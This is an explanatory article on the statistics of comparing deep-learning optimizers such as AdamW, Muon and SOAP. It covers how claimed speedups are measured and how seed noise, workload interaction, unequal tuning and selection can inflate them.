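# Why One Benchmark Is Weak Evidence for a Better Deep-Learning Optimizer

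## Optimizers, schedules and what a claimed speedup means

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. An optimizer that needed half the steps would have saved roughly half the cost of training Google's language model PaLM, which took two months on 6,144 chips and cost about $10 million according to *Sophia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023).

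Most developers of language models use the AdamW optimizer, which is also the usual baseline against which researchers compare new optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) collected the speedups that researchers had claimed over AdamW. The claimed speedup was 3× for DION, 1.4× for SOAP, and 2× for Sophia, Muon, MARS, Cautious AdamW, FOCUS, SWAN, SPlus and a version of Adam with separate learning rates for different blocks of the network. A 2× speedup means reaching the same loss with half the training. Several of these figures shrank when Wen and colleagues retested the methods against a better-tuned AdamW.

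### The update rules

The oldest rule still in wide use is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), "stochastic" because each batch is a random sample of the data. Practitioners usually add momentum, a running sum of past gradients that smooths out the noise. Slightly adapted from Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, a survey of optimizers for language models, the rule is:

bₜ = μbₜ₋₁ + gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜbₜ

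Here θₜ is the list of all weights at step t, gₜ is the gradient, and bₜ is the running sum. The momentum coefficient μ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. At μ = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps ago still contributes about a third of its original size. The learning rate ηₜ scales the whole step. Every weight shares the same ηₜ, which is a handicap in language models because typical gradient sizes differ greatly between parts of the network.

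AdamW deals with this by giving each weight its own step size:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜλ)θₜ − ηₜ m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The first line keeps a moving average of the gradient and the second a moving average of its square, entry by entry, with β₁ and β₂ setting the length of each average. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small early on. The hats mark the averages after correcting for this by dividing by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ, respectively. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v̂ₜ makes weights with steadily large or steadily small gradients all move by roughly ηₜ.

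The remaining symbol, λ, is the weight decay. Each step shrinks every weight by the fraction ηₜλ. Common implementations of the older Adam added this shrinkage to the gradient, so the adaptive division rescaled it too. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took it out of the gradient step, which gave AdamW its W, and found that Adam then did substantially better on image classification. They also reported that the best λ no longer depended on the learning rate. In practice the two still interact, because the shrinkage per step is their product. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) therefore tunes them jointly. Good settings lie on a narrow diagonal in a plot of learning rate against weight decay.

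Muon belongs to the matrix-based optimizers, which transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix instead of scaling each entry by itself. The documentation page PyTorch's *Muon*, from a widely used software library for neural networks, gives the rule in a form equivalent to this:

Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Oₜ = NS(Gₜ + μMₜ)

Wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜλ)Wₜ − ηₜ s Oₜ

W is the weight matrix of one layer, G its gradient, M the momentum, and s a scale factor that depends on the matrix's shape. NS stands for the Newton–Schulz iteration. Every matrix factors into UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and Σ holds the singular values, which measure the matrix's strength along each direction. Newton–Schulz moves all the singular values towards 1, leaving approximately UVᵀ. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) describes Muon as removing the singular values and preserving the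 directions, so a direction that is weak in the gradient gets about as large a step as a strong one. The program first scales the matrix down to get X, then five times replaces X with aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, where a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315. This takes only matrix multiplications, which are fast on graphics processors.

Two details complicate comparisons with Muon. It updates only the two-dimensional weight matrices in the hidden layers and leaves the rest (embeddings, output layer, biases) to AdamW, so a "Muon run" usually uses two optimizers and often two learning rates. The name also covers more than one algorithm. *MeqMuon* (2026) lists weight decay and the matching of update sizes to AdamW's as later additions for large models. PyTorch offers two choices for the scaling factor s: the original √max(1, rows/columns), and 0.2√max(rows, columns) from the Chinese company Moonshot.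 For a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096, the first gives 1 and the second 12.8, so the same nominal learning rate produces steps almost thirteen times as large under the second option.

SOAP runs AdamW in rotated coordinates taken from Shampoo, an earlier matrix-based optimizer. Sophia divides the averaged gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature for each weight and caps the result. MARS corrects each gradient using its difference from the previous one, and Cautious AdamW skips the entries of an update whose sign disagrees with the current gradient. DION makes matrix updates similar to Muon's but is designed to reduce communication between machines.

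All optimizers have hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher chooses before training, such as learning rate, weight decay and batch size. A method's tuning budget is the number of combinations of these settings the researcher may try before reporting the method's best result.

### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate has the subscript t because it changes during training, following a plan called a learning-rate schedule. Most schedules begin with a warmup, a short rise from a low value, partly because AdamW's averages are unreliable at the start. A cosine schedule then lowers the rate smoothly over the rest of the run. The warmup-stable-decay schedule instead holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly near the end, typically over about the last tenth.

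With the second kind, the loss stays above that of a cosine run during the constant phase, then drops sharply as the learning rate decays, often ending lower. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the drop by picturing the loss as a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Because gradients from small batches are noisy, each step throws the weights up one side of the valley or the other. A higher learning rate throws them further up the sides but also moves them downstream faster. The measured loss is the height of the river plus the weights' height above it. When the learning rate falls, the height above the river shrinks quickly, and the loss then shows the progress already made downstream.

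In a textbook calculation, if the gradient noise across the valley has variance σ², the average excess loss at a small constant learning rate η settles near ησ²/4, whatever the curvature, so cutting the rate tenfold eventually removes nine tenths of the excess. The river valley is a conjecture about real networks. As evidence, the paper reports that the loss along a straight line between two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the constant-rate phase falls and then rises, as it would across a valley, while between two checkpoints from the decay phase it falls steadily.

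The loss in the middle of a run depends on the current learning rate as well as on progress. A run whose learning rate has already fallen further can look better at that moment without having a lasting advantage. The safe comparison is between optimizers at the end of their complete schedules.

### Three ways to measure an advantage

Researchers compare optimizers on a workload, which is a complete training task with a dataset, a model, a loss function and a target to reach. The simplest measure is the final loss or accuracy on examples outside the training data, after both methods have trained for equally long. For a language model, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

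Time-to-target instead measures how many steps, or how many seconds, a method needs to reach a set level of performance. The decay effect complicates this measure, because a run that reaches the target halfway through its schedule would have reached it sooner on a shorter one. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *SOAP*, therefore shortened SOAP's cosine schedule until its final loss equalled AdamW's. They report that, at large batch sizes, SOAP needed over 40% fewer steps and over 35% less wall-clock time than AdamW. Taken at face value, these figures imply that each SOAP step takes about 8% longer than an AdamW step. Ranganath warns that such measures can give different results. For example, a method that needs 1.3× fewer steps but takes 10% longer per step is only 1.18× faster in wall-clock time.

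The size of a claimed speedup also depends on its wording. Taking 40% fewer steps is a speedup of 1/0.6, or 1.67×, whereas making 40% more progress per step is a speedup of 1.4×, the figure Wen and colleagues list for SOAP. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) claimed over 30% extra sample efficiency in *Muon*, or over 1.3×. The 2× that Wen and colleagues list for Muon comes from Moonshot's later experiments.

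Token-equivalent speedup, the measure that Wen and colleagues use, is how many times more training data the baseline would need to reach the new method's loss. They train AdamW on several amounts of data D at each model size and fit the curve

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

where β is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, αD^(−B) is the reducible loss, and B sets how quickly more data shrinks it. (This β has nothing to do with AdamW's β₁ and β₂.) Suppose a new optimizer reaches loss L* with D* tokens. Setting L(D) = L* and solving for D gives the data that AdamW would need:

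D_AdamW = (α / (L* − β))^(1/B)

The speedup is D_AdamW / D*. When both methods train on the same data, this simplifies to (R / (R − δ))^(1/B), where R is AdamW's reducible loss and δ is the gap in loss between the two methods. For small gaps, the speedup is about 1 + δ/(BR).

Take B = 0.3 and R = 0.6 as an illustration. (The exponent is realistic: Wen and colleagues obtained 0.28 for AdamW in a related formula that includes model size.) A gap of 0.012 then gives (0.6/0.588)^(3.33) = 1.07, a speedup of 7%, and a gap of 0.003 gives 1.7%. Later in training, when less reducible loss remains, identical gaps turn into much larger ratios:

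| Gap in loss | Speedup at R = 0.6 | Speedup at R = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 0.012 | 7% | 23% |
| 0.035 | 22% | 90% |

In real runs, too, a small drop in loss can correspond to a large speedup. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters (weights), Wen and colleagues report final AdamW losses of 2.905, 2.836, 2.787 and 2.752 as the training data doubles three times. The last doubling, from about 97 to 193 billion tokens, lowers the loss by 0.035, or just over 1%. An optimizer that reached 2.752 with about 97 billion tokens would be credited with a 2× speedup.

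Xin makes a similar conversion from loss to compute, measuring loss in bits per byte of text. In a test of a modified weight decay for Muon, a loss gap of 0.035 converted to 1.52× in compute when both versions shared an untuned setting. After both were tuned, the gap was 0.0026, which converted to 1.03×. This doesn't make the ratio wrong, since extra data does produce small reductions in loss, but the conversion magnifies errors along with gains. The AdamW fit with the exponent of 0.28 has a typical error of 0.003, as large as the smallest gap in the table, and β is an extrapolation that no run reaches.

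### From one result to a general claim

A reported 2× speedup usually comes from a few runs. A reader who switches optimizers because of it is assuming that the speedup will also hold with other seeds, with well-tuned settings, on other datasets and architectures, and at larger scales.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed changes the final loss a little, and the spread of these results is the seed variance. It sets a noise floor, the smallest difference that seed variance cannot explain for a given number of runs. In Xin's smallest models, the standard deviation of the gap across seeds was about 0.0007 bits per byte. Only the repeated runs could show whether a gap of 0.0026 was large or small.

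Inferring from a measured speedup that one optimizer is faster when both are tuned assumes that both ran near their best. Jordan and colleagues advise anyone replacing an already-tuned AdamW with Muon to tune only Muon's learning rate and leave the other settings alone. This advice suits a user whose AdamW is well tuned. Readers of a published comparison have to trust that the baseline was well tuned or look for each method's tuning budget, because a badly chosen learning rate for AdamW raises the measured speedup just as a better optimizer would.

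Even when a gain is large and appears in repeated, well-tuned runs, part of it may not carry over to other tasks. This part is the workload interaction. For example, Liu and colleagues note that Lion, an optimizer discovered by an automated search, was substantially faster than Adam on image models but gave only a limited speedup on language models. They measured their own 2× speedup for Sophia on two families of GPT-style language models, each trained on one collection of text. Developers can also unintentionally fit a method to their test tasks by keeping the changes that happen to help there. Testing on a held-out workload, which the developers do not see until the method is fixed, guards against this.

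Scale has two parts, the size of the model and the amount of data per parameter. The second is often given as a Chinchilla ratio, named after a study that found about 20 tokens per parameter to be compute-optimal; 8× means eight times that. Vyas and colleagues tested SOAP on models of 360 and 660 million parameters and report that its advantage held in longer runs at 100 tokens per parameter, or 5×. Liu and colleagues argued from models of 125 to 770 million parameters that Sophia's lead over AdamW grows with model size. Production models are far larger. Microsoft AI's MAI-Base-2, which according to Xin uses Muon for its hidden layers, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than two thousand times as many as the largest model in Wen and colleagues' comparison.

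## How chance and selection produce apparent gains

### The parts of a measured gain

Suppose a researcher trains the same model with AdamW and with a new optimizer, and the new one ends with a lower loss. The gap D between the two losses is a sum of four parts:

D = G + W + T + S

G is the general effect, the new optimizer's average advantage across all the workloads a reader cares about, with both methods at their best settings. W is the workload interaction, the amount by which the true advantage on this workload differs from that average. T is the difference in tuning, which is positive when the researcher got the new method closer to its best settings than they got the baseline to its own. S is seed noise, the random variation in these particular runs.

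People who call an optimizer better usually mean that its general effect, G, is positive. A single comparison measures only the sum of G and other effects. A gap of 0.012 might consist of a general effect of 0.002, an interaction of 0.006, a tuning difference of 0.003 and 0.001 of luck, or it might be entirely general effect.

### Why more seeds stop helping

We ignore tuning for now by setting T to zero. Across workloads, W has mean zero and standard deviation τ. Across seeds, the final loss of either method has standard deviation σ (unrelated to the gradient noise of the river valley). The researcher tests m workloads and runs each method with n seeds on each workload.

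On one workload, the mean of n independent runs has a variance of σ²/n. The gap is the difference between two such means, so its variance from seeds is 2σ²/n. The interaction adds τ² to this, however many seeds the researcher runs. Averaging over m independent workloads divides everything by m:

Var(mean gain) = τ²/m + 2σ²/(mn)

*A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis* (Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues, 2010) derives the same formula for combining several studies. The 2 is absent because the formula is for averaging single scores, not differences. In the paper's example, a researcher wants the mean aptitude score of first-year students at all Californian colleges and tests students at five of them. Testing more students at those five gives a better estimate of each college's mean, but the colleges may still be unusual.

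If τ = 0.010 and σ = 0.003, for example, one workload with one seed per method gives a variance of 0.0001 + 0.000018, so the standard error is 0.0109. Ten seeds per method would lower the standard error only to 0.0101, and infinitely many would leave it at 0.0100. Spreading the same twenty runs over ten workloads would lower it to 0.0034.

Suppose the ten-seed comparison on one workload gives a gap of 0.012, the size that converted to a 7% speedup in the earlier example. The standard error from seed noise alone is 0.0013, so the gap is about nine standard errors from zero, and the new optimizer is almost certainly better on this workload. As an estimate of G, though, the same gap is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, and an optimizer with no general advantage would show a gap at least that large on about 12% of workloads. A researcher with one workload can't calculate the right error bar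 for G, because it depends on τ, the spread between workloads, which can't be estimated from a single workload.

The value of τ above is made up, but the real spread between datasets can be large. In *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies*, Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues (2013) tested versions of a simple classifier on 50 gene-expression datasets. Using 20 selected variables instead of all of them lowered the error rate by 4.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation across datasets of about 10 points. That average was more than three standard errors from zero, but with only five datasets it would have been about one. They conclude that comparisons on the usual five to ten datasets have far too little chance of detecting a real difference. They also split the variance into parts between and within datasets, and remark that many researchers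 treat the between-dataset part as a nuisance, sometimes dropping datasets that behave differently from the rest.

The same limit applies to tests of finished language models, where questions correspond to workloads and repeated answers to seeds. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

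The formula assumes that the m workloads are a random sample from the population the reader cares about. Boulesteix and colleagues adopt this assumption for simplicity but doubt it, since researchers may take their datasets from a favorite database that contains, say, too many small ones. A developer who tests ten small language models on web text estimates the gain for that kind of workload. For someone who trains image models, the difference between the two populations biases this estimate, and ten more workloads of the same kind would not reduce the bias. Someone who will only ever train one workload wants to know G + W for that workload and can ignore τ.

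Seeds do not remove errors in tuning either. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, treat the chosen hyperparameters as random, because a slightly different search would have ended at slightly different settings. If a researcher tunes a method once and then runs k seeds at the settings found, all k results share the luck of that one search. When each result has variance V and the average correlation between results is ρ, the variance of their mean is

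V/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρV

As the number of seeds grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second approaches ρV. At ρ = 0.1, a thousand seeds give slightly less precision than ten complete repetitions of tuning and training.

### Keeping the best of several runs

So far the researcher has reported every run. If the researcher instead chooses among runs, seed noise alone produces an apparent gain. Suppose the "new" optimizer is identical to the baseline and seed noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The researcher runs the baseline once and the new method k times, then reports the new method's best result.

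Measure each run's luck in units of σ, with positive values for a lower loss. The chance that one run's luck is below x is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution, so the chance that all k are below x is Φ(x)ᵏ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the best run, and the average of the best is

Eₖ = k ∫ x Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the bell curve itself and the integral runs over all x. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general version, which also covers the second-best run, the third-best and so on. The table converts the result into a gap in loss at σ = 0.003, and then into a token-equivalent speedup with the same illustrative curve as before (B = 0.3, with R the baseline's reducible loss).

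| Runs of the new method (k) | Expected gain | Gap at σ = 0.003 | Speedup at R = 0.6 | Speedup at R = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.0017 | 0.9% | 3% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.0035 | 2% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.0046 | 2.6% | 8% |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 0.0067 | 3.8% | 12% |

A developer who tries fifty small changes to an optimizer, none of which does anything, and keeps the one with the lowest loss has selected the best of fifty seeds without deliberately repeating a run. The apparent gain from keeping the best of k runs grows slowly with k. It would vanish on average if the developer ran the winning configuration again with a new seed, or if the baseline got the same number of tries.

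Unequal tuning budgets can produce an apparent gain in a similar way. Suppose again that the two methods are identical, and that the researcher tries 50 random settings of the new one and 5 of the baseline. All 55 settings come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The new method therefore wins with probability 50/55, or 91%, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided there are no ties. If the losses are normally distributed across settings with standard deviation s, the expected gap between the two methods' best losses is (2.25 − 1.16)s, or about 1.1s.

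Real tuning results depart from the normal curve because no setting gets the loss below some floor. Once a search has come close to that floor, further tries add little. A baseline given 50 tries may therefore be at almost no disadvantage against a competitor given 500, while a baseline run only at its default setting may be far behind.

The spread s includes real differences between settings, and it can be much larger than σ. A good learning rate remains good when the seed changes. Most of a gain from unequal tuning would therefore persist in runs with new seeds, even though tuning the baseline fairly would eliminate it.

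### Choosing the workload

A method with no general advantage still wins on some workloads. If its chance of winning on each workload is one half, it will lose on all of five independent workloads with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. A developer could therefore truthfully report at least one win with probability 31/32, or about 97%. With ten workloads, the probability is 1,023/1,024.

The size of the best win can be calculated in the same way as the best of k runs, with a different standard deviation. With one seed per method, the gap on a workload has a standard deviation of √(τ² + 2σ²), which is 0.0109 in the running example. The largest of five gaps is then 1.16 times this on average, or 0.0126, which is about a 7% speedup at R = 0.6. Most of this gap comes from workload interaction, so about 0.0107 would remain on average if the developer reran the comparison on the winning workload with a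 hundred seeds. An independent laboratory that repeated the experiment exactly would also confirm the gap. The expected gap would fall to zero only in a test on other workloads.

Developers who unintentionally fit a method to their test tasks select in this way without hiding any results. They keep the design choices that help on those tasks, and these choices tend to have a positive W there. Boulesteix and colleagues warn that such a method is likely to do much worse on other datasets.

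The figure of 31/32 assumes that the five workloads are independent, and they often aren't. SMOTE is a technique for training classifiers when one class is rare, and *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) counts the datasets in 73 papers about it. The papers contain 1,755 named entries but only 775 different datasets, which form 491 families when versions cut from the same source are grouped together. The review advises researchers to report the number of families and not to treat each version as independent evidence. In optimizer research, five sizes of the same language model trained on the same text raise a similar problem.

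When results on different workloads are correlated, a useless method is less likely to win at least once but more likely to win on all of them. If the gaps on any two of the five workloads have a correlation of one half, the chance of at least one win falls from 31/32, its value under independence, to 5/6, so there is less likely to be a win to select. But the chance of winning on all five rises from 1/32 to 1/6, which makes such a result much weaker evidence than it looks. Miller measured the effect of dependence on error bars using DROP, a reading-comprehension test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for the correlation between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error.

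### The winner's curse

In auctions, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Economists call this the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies a related problem in decision analysis. When an analyst ranks several options by estimates that each contain some error, the top option tends to rank first partly because its error was favorable. Its true value is therefore lower than its estimate on average, even when each estimate is unbiased.

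New optimizers go through this kind of ranking when readers pay attention to the largest reported gains. Suppose the true general effects of all the optimizers that people try are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of γ, and that each team measures its own optimizer once, with equal tuning and no selection. The expected general effect behind a measured gain D is then

E(G given D) = D × γ² / (γ² + Var(mean gain))

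with the variance from the earlier formula. Let γ be 0.005, and let a team report a gain of 0.020. If the team used one workload and one seed per method, the expected general effect is 0.0035, less than a fifth of the measured gain. Ten seeds raise it only to 0.0039. If the 0.020 had been an average over ten workloads with one seed each, it would be 0.0136.

No team in this example did anything wrong. The discount arises because small true effects are more common than large ones, so a large measured gain is more likely to be a small effect plus a favorable error than a large effect plus an unfavorable one. The result depends heavily on γ, which nobody knows. A reader who thinks big improvements to AdamW are common should discount less.

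### The garden of forking paths

The calculations above treat selection as a choice among existing results. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem. They distinguish four procedures. In the simplest, only one test is possible. In the next, the researcher picks one of many possible tests before seeing the data. The most extreme is "fishing", running many tests and reporting the best. The fourth, which they think is common, falls in between. The researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently.

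In an optimizer comparison, this might happen as follows. A team trains a language model with AdamW and with its new method, then looks at the loss curves. If the new method ends lower, the team reports the final loss. If the two end level but the new one got there sooner, the team reports time-to-target. If the new method is ahead only at large batch sizes, the team presents it as an optimizer for large batches. Each choice is sensible, and the team does only one analysis. But if each of the three routes had an independent 5% chance of a false success, the chance of ending up with one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. (Real routes overlap, so the true figure would be lower.)

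The usual safeguard against luck is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Gelman and Loken argue that what researchers would have done with different data matters, because a p-value is by definition a statement about data that might have occurred, though they concede that it may seem unfair to criticize researchers for analyses they never ran. In a comment on the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, Gelman (2016) adds that disclosing every analysis is therefore not enough. In *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, Rubin (2017) weighs four remedies: a stricter significance threshold, fixing the analysis in advance, reporting how the result changes under other analyses, and giving up this kind of accept-or-reject testing.

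Even researchers with no method of their own to promote face many such choices. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) took an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival on 18 datasets and varied the decisions behind it. They considered the full set of datasets and eight subsets of it, two performance measures, and four ways of filling in results for failed runs, which makes 72 combinations before any decision about how to combine the datasets into one ranking. They found that the ranking of the methods varied with these decisions, and they note that readers cannot check whether researchers made them before or after seeing the results.

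Gelman and Loken say that forking paths would not be a huge problem if differences and samples were large and errors were small. Selection alone rarely produces a very large gap. With τ = 0.010 and σ = 0.003, a method with no general effect would reach a gap of 0.035 on the best of five workloads only about three times in a thousand. A gap that large suggests a real general advantage, a much larger τ, or a difference in tuning. Tuning accounted for nearly all of the 0.035 gap in Xin's weight-decay test.

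### What No Free Lunch implies

David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem states, roughly, that all learning methods perform equally well on unseen examples when averaged over every possible problem. It can therefore seem to rule out a generally better optimizer. To see why the theorem holds, suppose four unseen examples each have a true label of 0 or 1, and all 16 possible sets of labels are equally likely. Any prediction for an example is right in 8 of the 16 cases. Every method therefore gets two of the four examples right on average, and a method that does better on some sets of labels must do worse on others.

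It follows that no optimizer can produce better predictions than AdamW on every conceivable problem. Boulesteix and colleagues cite the theorem to explain why nobody should expect a new method to win for all sample sizes and all data distributions. A claim that an optimizer is better in general has to refer to a population of workloads, and G has no meaning without one.

The theorem allows G to be nonzero for the workloads people train. Its average gives equal weight to every possible labeling, and almost all of these are random noise from which no method could learn anything. Text and images are highly structured, and a method that exploits this structure can do better on every real workload and worse only on problems that never come up. The theorem also doesn't give a value for τ. An optimizer's advantage could be nearly the same on all real workloads or vary widely between them, and only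 experiments on several workloads can show which is true.

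## Repeated training runs and the size of seed variance

The examples above assumed a seed standard deviation of σ = 0.003. To measure the real value, researchers train the same model repeatedly and change only the random choices. The result depends heavily on how they train and score the model.

### Separating the sources of randomness

Bouthillier and colleagues did this on five tasks. Two were image tasks, classifying small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and marking out objects in PascalVOC pictures. For two others, they fine-tuned (trained further) BERT, a language model already trained on general text, to judge the sentiment of a sentence or to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For the fifth, they used a small network to predict which protein fragments bind to a molecule of the immune system.

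On each task, they varied each random choice 200 times while holding the others fixed. The choices were the division of the data into training and test examples, the initial weights, the order of the data, the random alteration of training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three search methods. Changing the division of the data produced the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order. Repeating the hyperparameter search produced, on average, as much variance as changing the initial weights.

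How the data is split affects the score because test sets are small. If a network classifies 90% of images correctly, its accuracy across random sets of 10,000 test images has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 percentage points. This formula came close to the variation that Bouthillier and colleagues measured on their three classification tasks.

Researchers who repeat runs often change only the initial weights. On the task where this worked best, a hundred such runs gave about as precise an estimate as two complete repetitions of tuning and training. A hundred runs that varied everything except the hyperparameters gave about as precise an estimate as 2 to 100 complete repetitions, depending on the task. Those hundred runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for a hundred complete repetitions.

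Bouthillier and colleagues then used the variances they had measured to simulate pairs of methods, and checked how often three decision rules gave the wrong answer. They counted an improvement as meaningful if the new method would win at least 75% of paired runs.

| Rule for accepting the new method | Accepts a useless method | Misses a meaningful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, gap of at least 2σ | about 10% | about 75% |
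| Average of 50 runs each, gap of at least 2σ | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of wins in 50 paired runs, with a confidence interval | about 5% | about 30% |

The 2σ threshold was set to match the average published improvement, and it explains why averaging fifty runs misses more improvements than a single run does. The gap between two runs has a standard deviation of √2σ, so a method that scores higher in 75% of paired runs has a true advantage of only 0.95σ. A single pair sometimes clears the threshold by luck, but an average of fifty almost never does because it stays close to 0.95σ. The extra runs are useful only if the researcher lowers the threshold as the noise shrinks, as the third rule in effect does.

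### The best and worst of 10,000 seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, at 30 seconds per run. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed reached 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points. Across another 500 seeds with twice the training time, the standard deviation was 0.20 points and the gap between the worst and best seeds was 1.27 points.

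On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Picard fine-tuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each. The standard deviations in accuracy were about 0.1 points, and the best and worst seeds for each network differed by 0.37 to 0.46 points. Picard notes that computer-vision researchers widely treat a difference of 0.5 points on ImageNet as significant. The measured variation probably understates the effect of the seed, because all runs of a network started from the same pretrained weights, with only the last layer initialized randomly.

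The gap between the best and worst seeds mostly reflects how many were tried. For a normal distribution, the expected gap is 7.7 standard deviations among 10,000 draws, 6.1 among 500 and 4.5 among 50. With Picard's standard deviations, this gives 1.77, 1.21 and about 0.45 points, close to the gaps he found. The extreme seeds are therefore not unusual, and two ordinary runs of the short CIFAR-10 training would differ by far less than 1.82 points. Picard is concerned that the field as a whole searches through many seeds. The major computer-vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, and each team has usually tried many small changes, each of which acts as a new seed.

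### Whether a lucky run is a better model

Picard found that the spread stopped shrinking once training had converged, and took this to mean that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best seeds exceeded 95%.

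Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds gave better networks, runs that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

The explanation is that the networks make their errors almost independently. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly and 60.7% another. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and the measured share was 21.83%. A network's score is then like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of differently weighted coins. With εᵢ as the share of runs that get image i wrong and n as the number of images, the variance of the score would be

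(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan used the small excess to estimate that the networks' accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of new images. About 95% of the variance on the test set was therefore luck with those particular images. The estimate for ImageNet was similar, at 0.034 points.

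The split-half test is strong evidence against Picard's interpretation, at least for this kind of training. Researchers still can't ignore the spread, because readers of a published comparison see only the test scores. If two identical methods were run once each, the difference between their CIFAR-10 test scores would have a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Jordan's result also shows that choosing the best of many runs raises the score without producing a better model, and that either a larger test set or more runs would reduce the noise.

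Jordan also found cases where the differences between runs were real. After only 4 epochs, the standard deviation between runs was 0.56 points on the test set, and an estimated 0.52 points would have remained on unlimited new images. Doubling the best learning rate raised the test-set standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but made the real variance about five times as large. Real differences were also larger on test images unlike the training images, such as sketches. People comparing optimizers often use short runs and high learning rates, so their seed noise may include more real variation than Jordan's standard training did.

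### Pretraining loss

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, uses large amounts of general text. Researchers usually compare models at this stage by their loss on a validation set, which is text held out from training and can contain hundreds of millions of tokens. With that much text, chance in the choice of test examples has almost no effect, so the differences that remain between models are small but mostly real.

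Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a model of about 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens with five seeds. At the best settings they tried, the final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0027. The limited size of the validation set contributed a standard deviation of only 0.0006, or about 5% of the variance. The spread across seeds was up to three times as large at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes.

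*Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) gives similar figures for four optimizers on a 125-million-parameter model: AdamW, the Muon variant NorMuon, and a version of each that needs no learning-rate decay.

| Optimizer | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorMuon | 3.292 | 3.305 | 3.304 | 0.006 |
| Schedule-free NorMuon | 3.318 | 3.320 | 3.316 | 0.002 |
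| AdamW | 3.354 | 3.348 | 3.348 | 0.003 |
| Schedule-free AdamW | 3.399 | 3.398 | 3.403 | 0.003 |

*AMUSE* (2026), which introduces another relative of Muon, reports results from five seeds per method. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was near 29, with a standard deviation across seeds of about 0.041, or about 0.0014 in loss. The new optimizer beat Muon on all five seeds, by an average of 0.164 in perplexity, or 0.0057 in loss.

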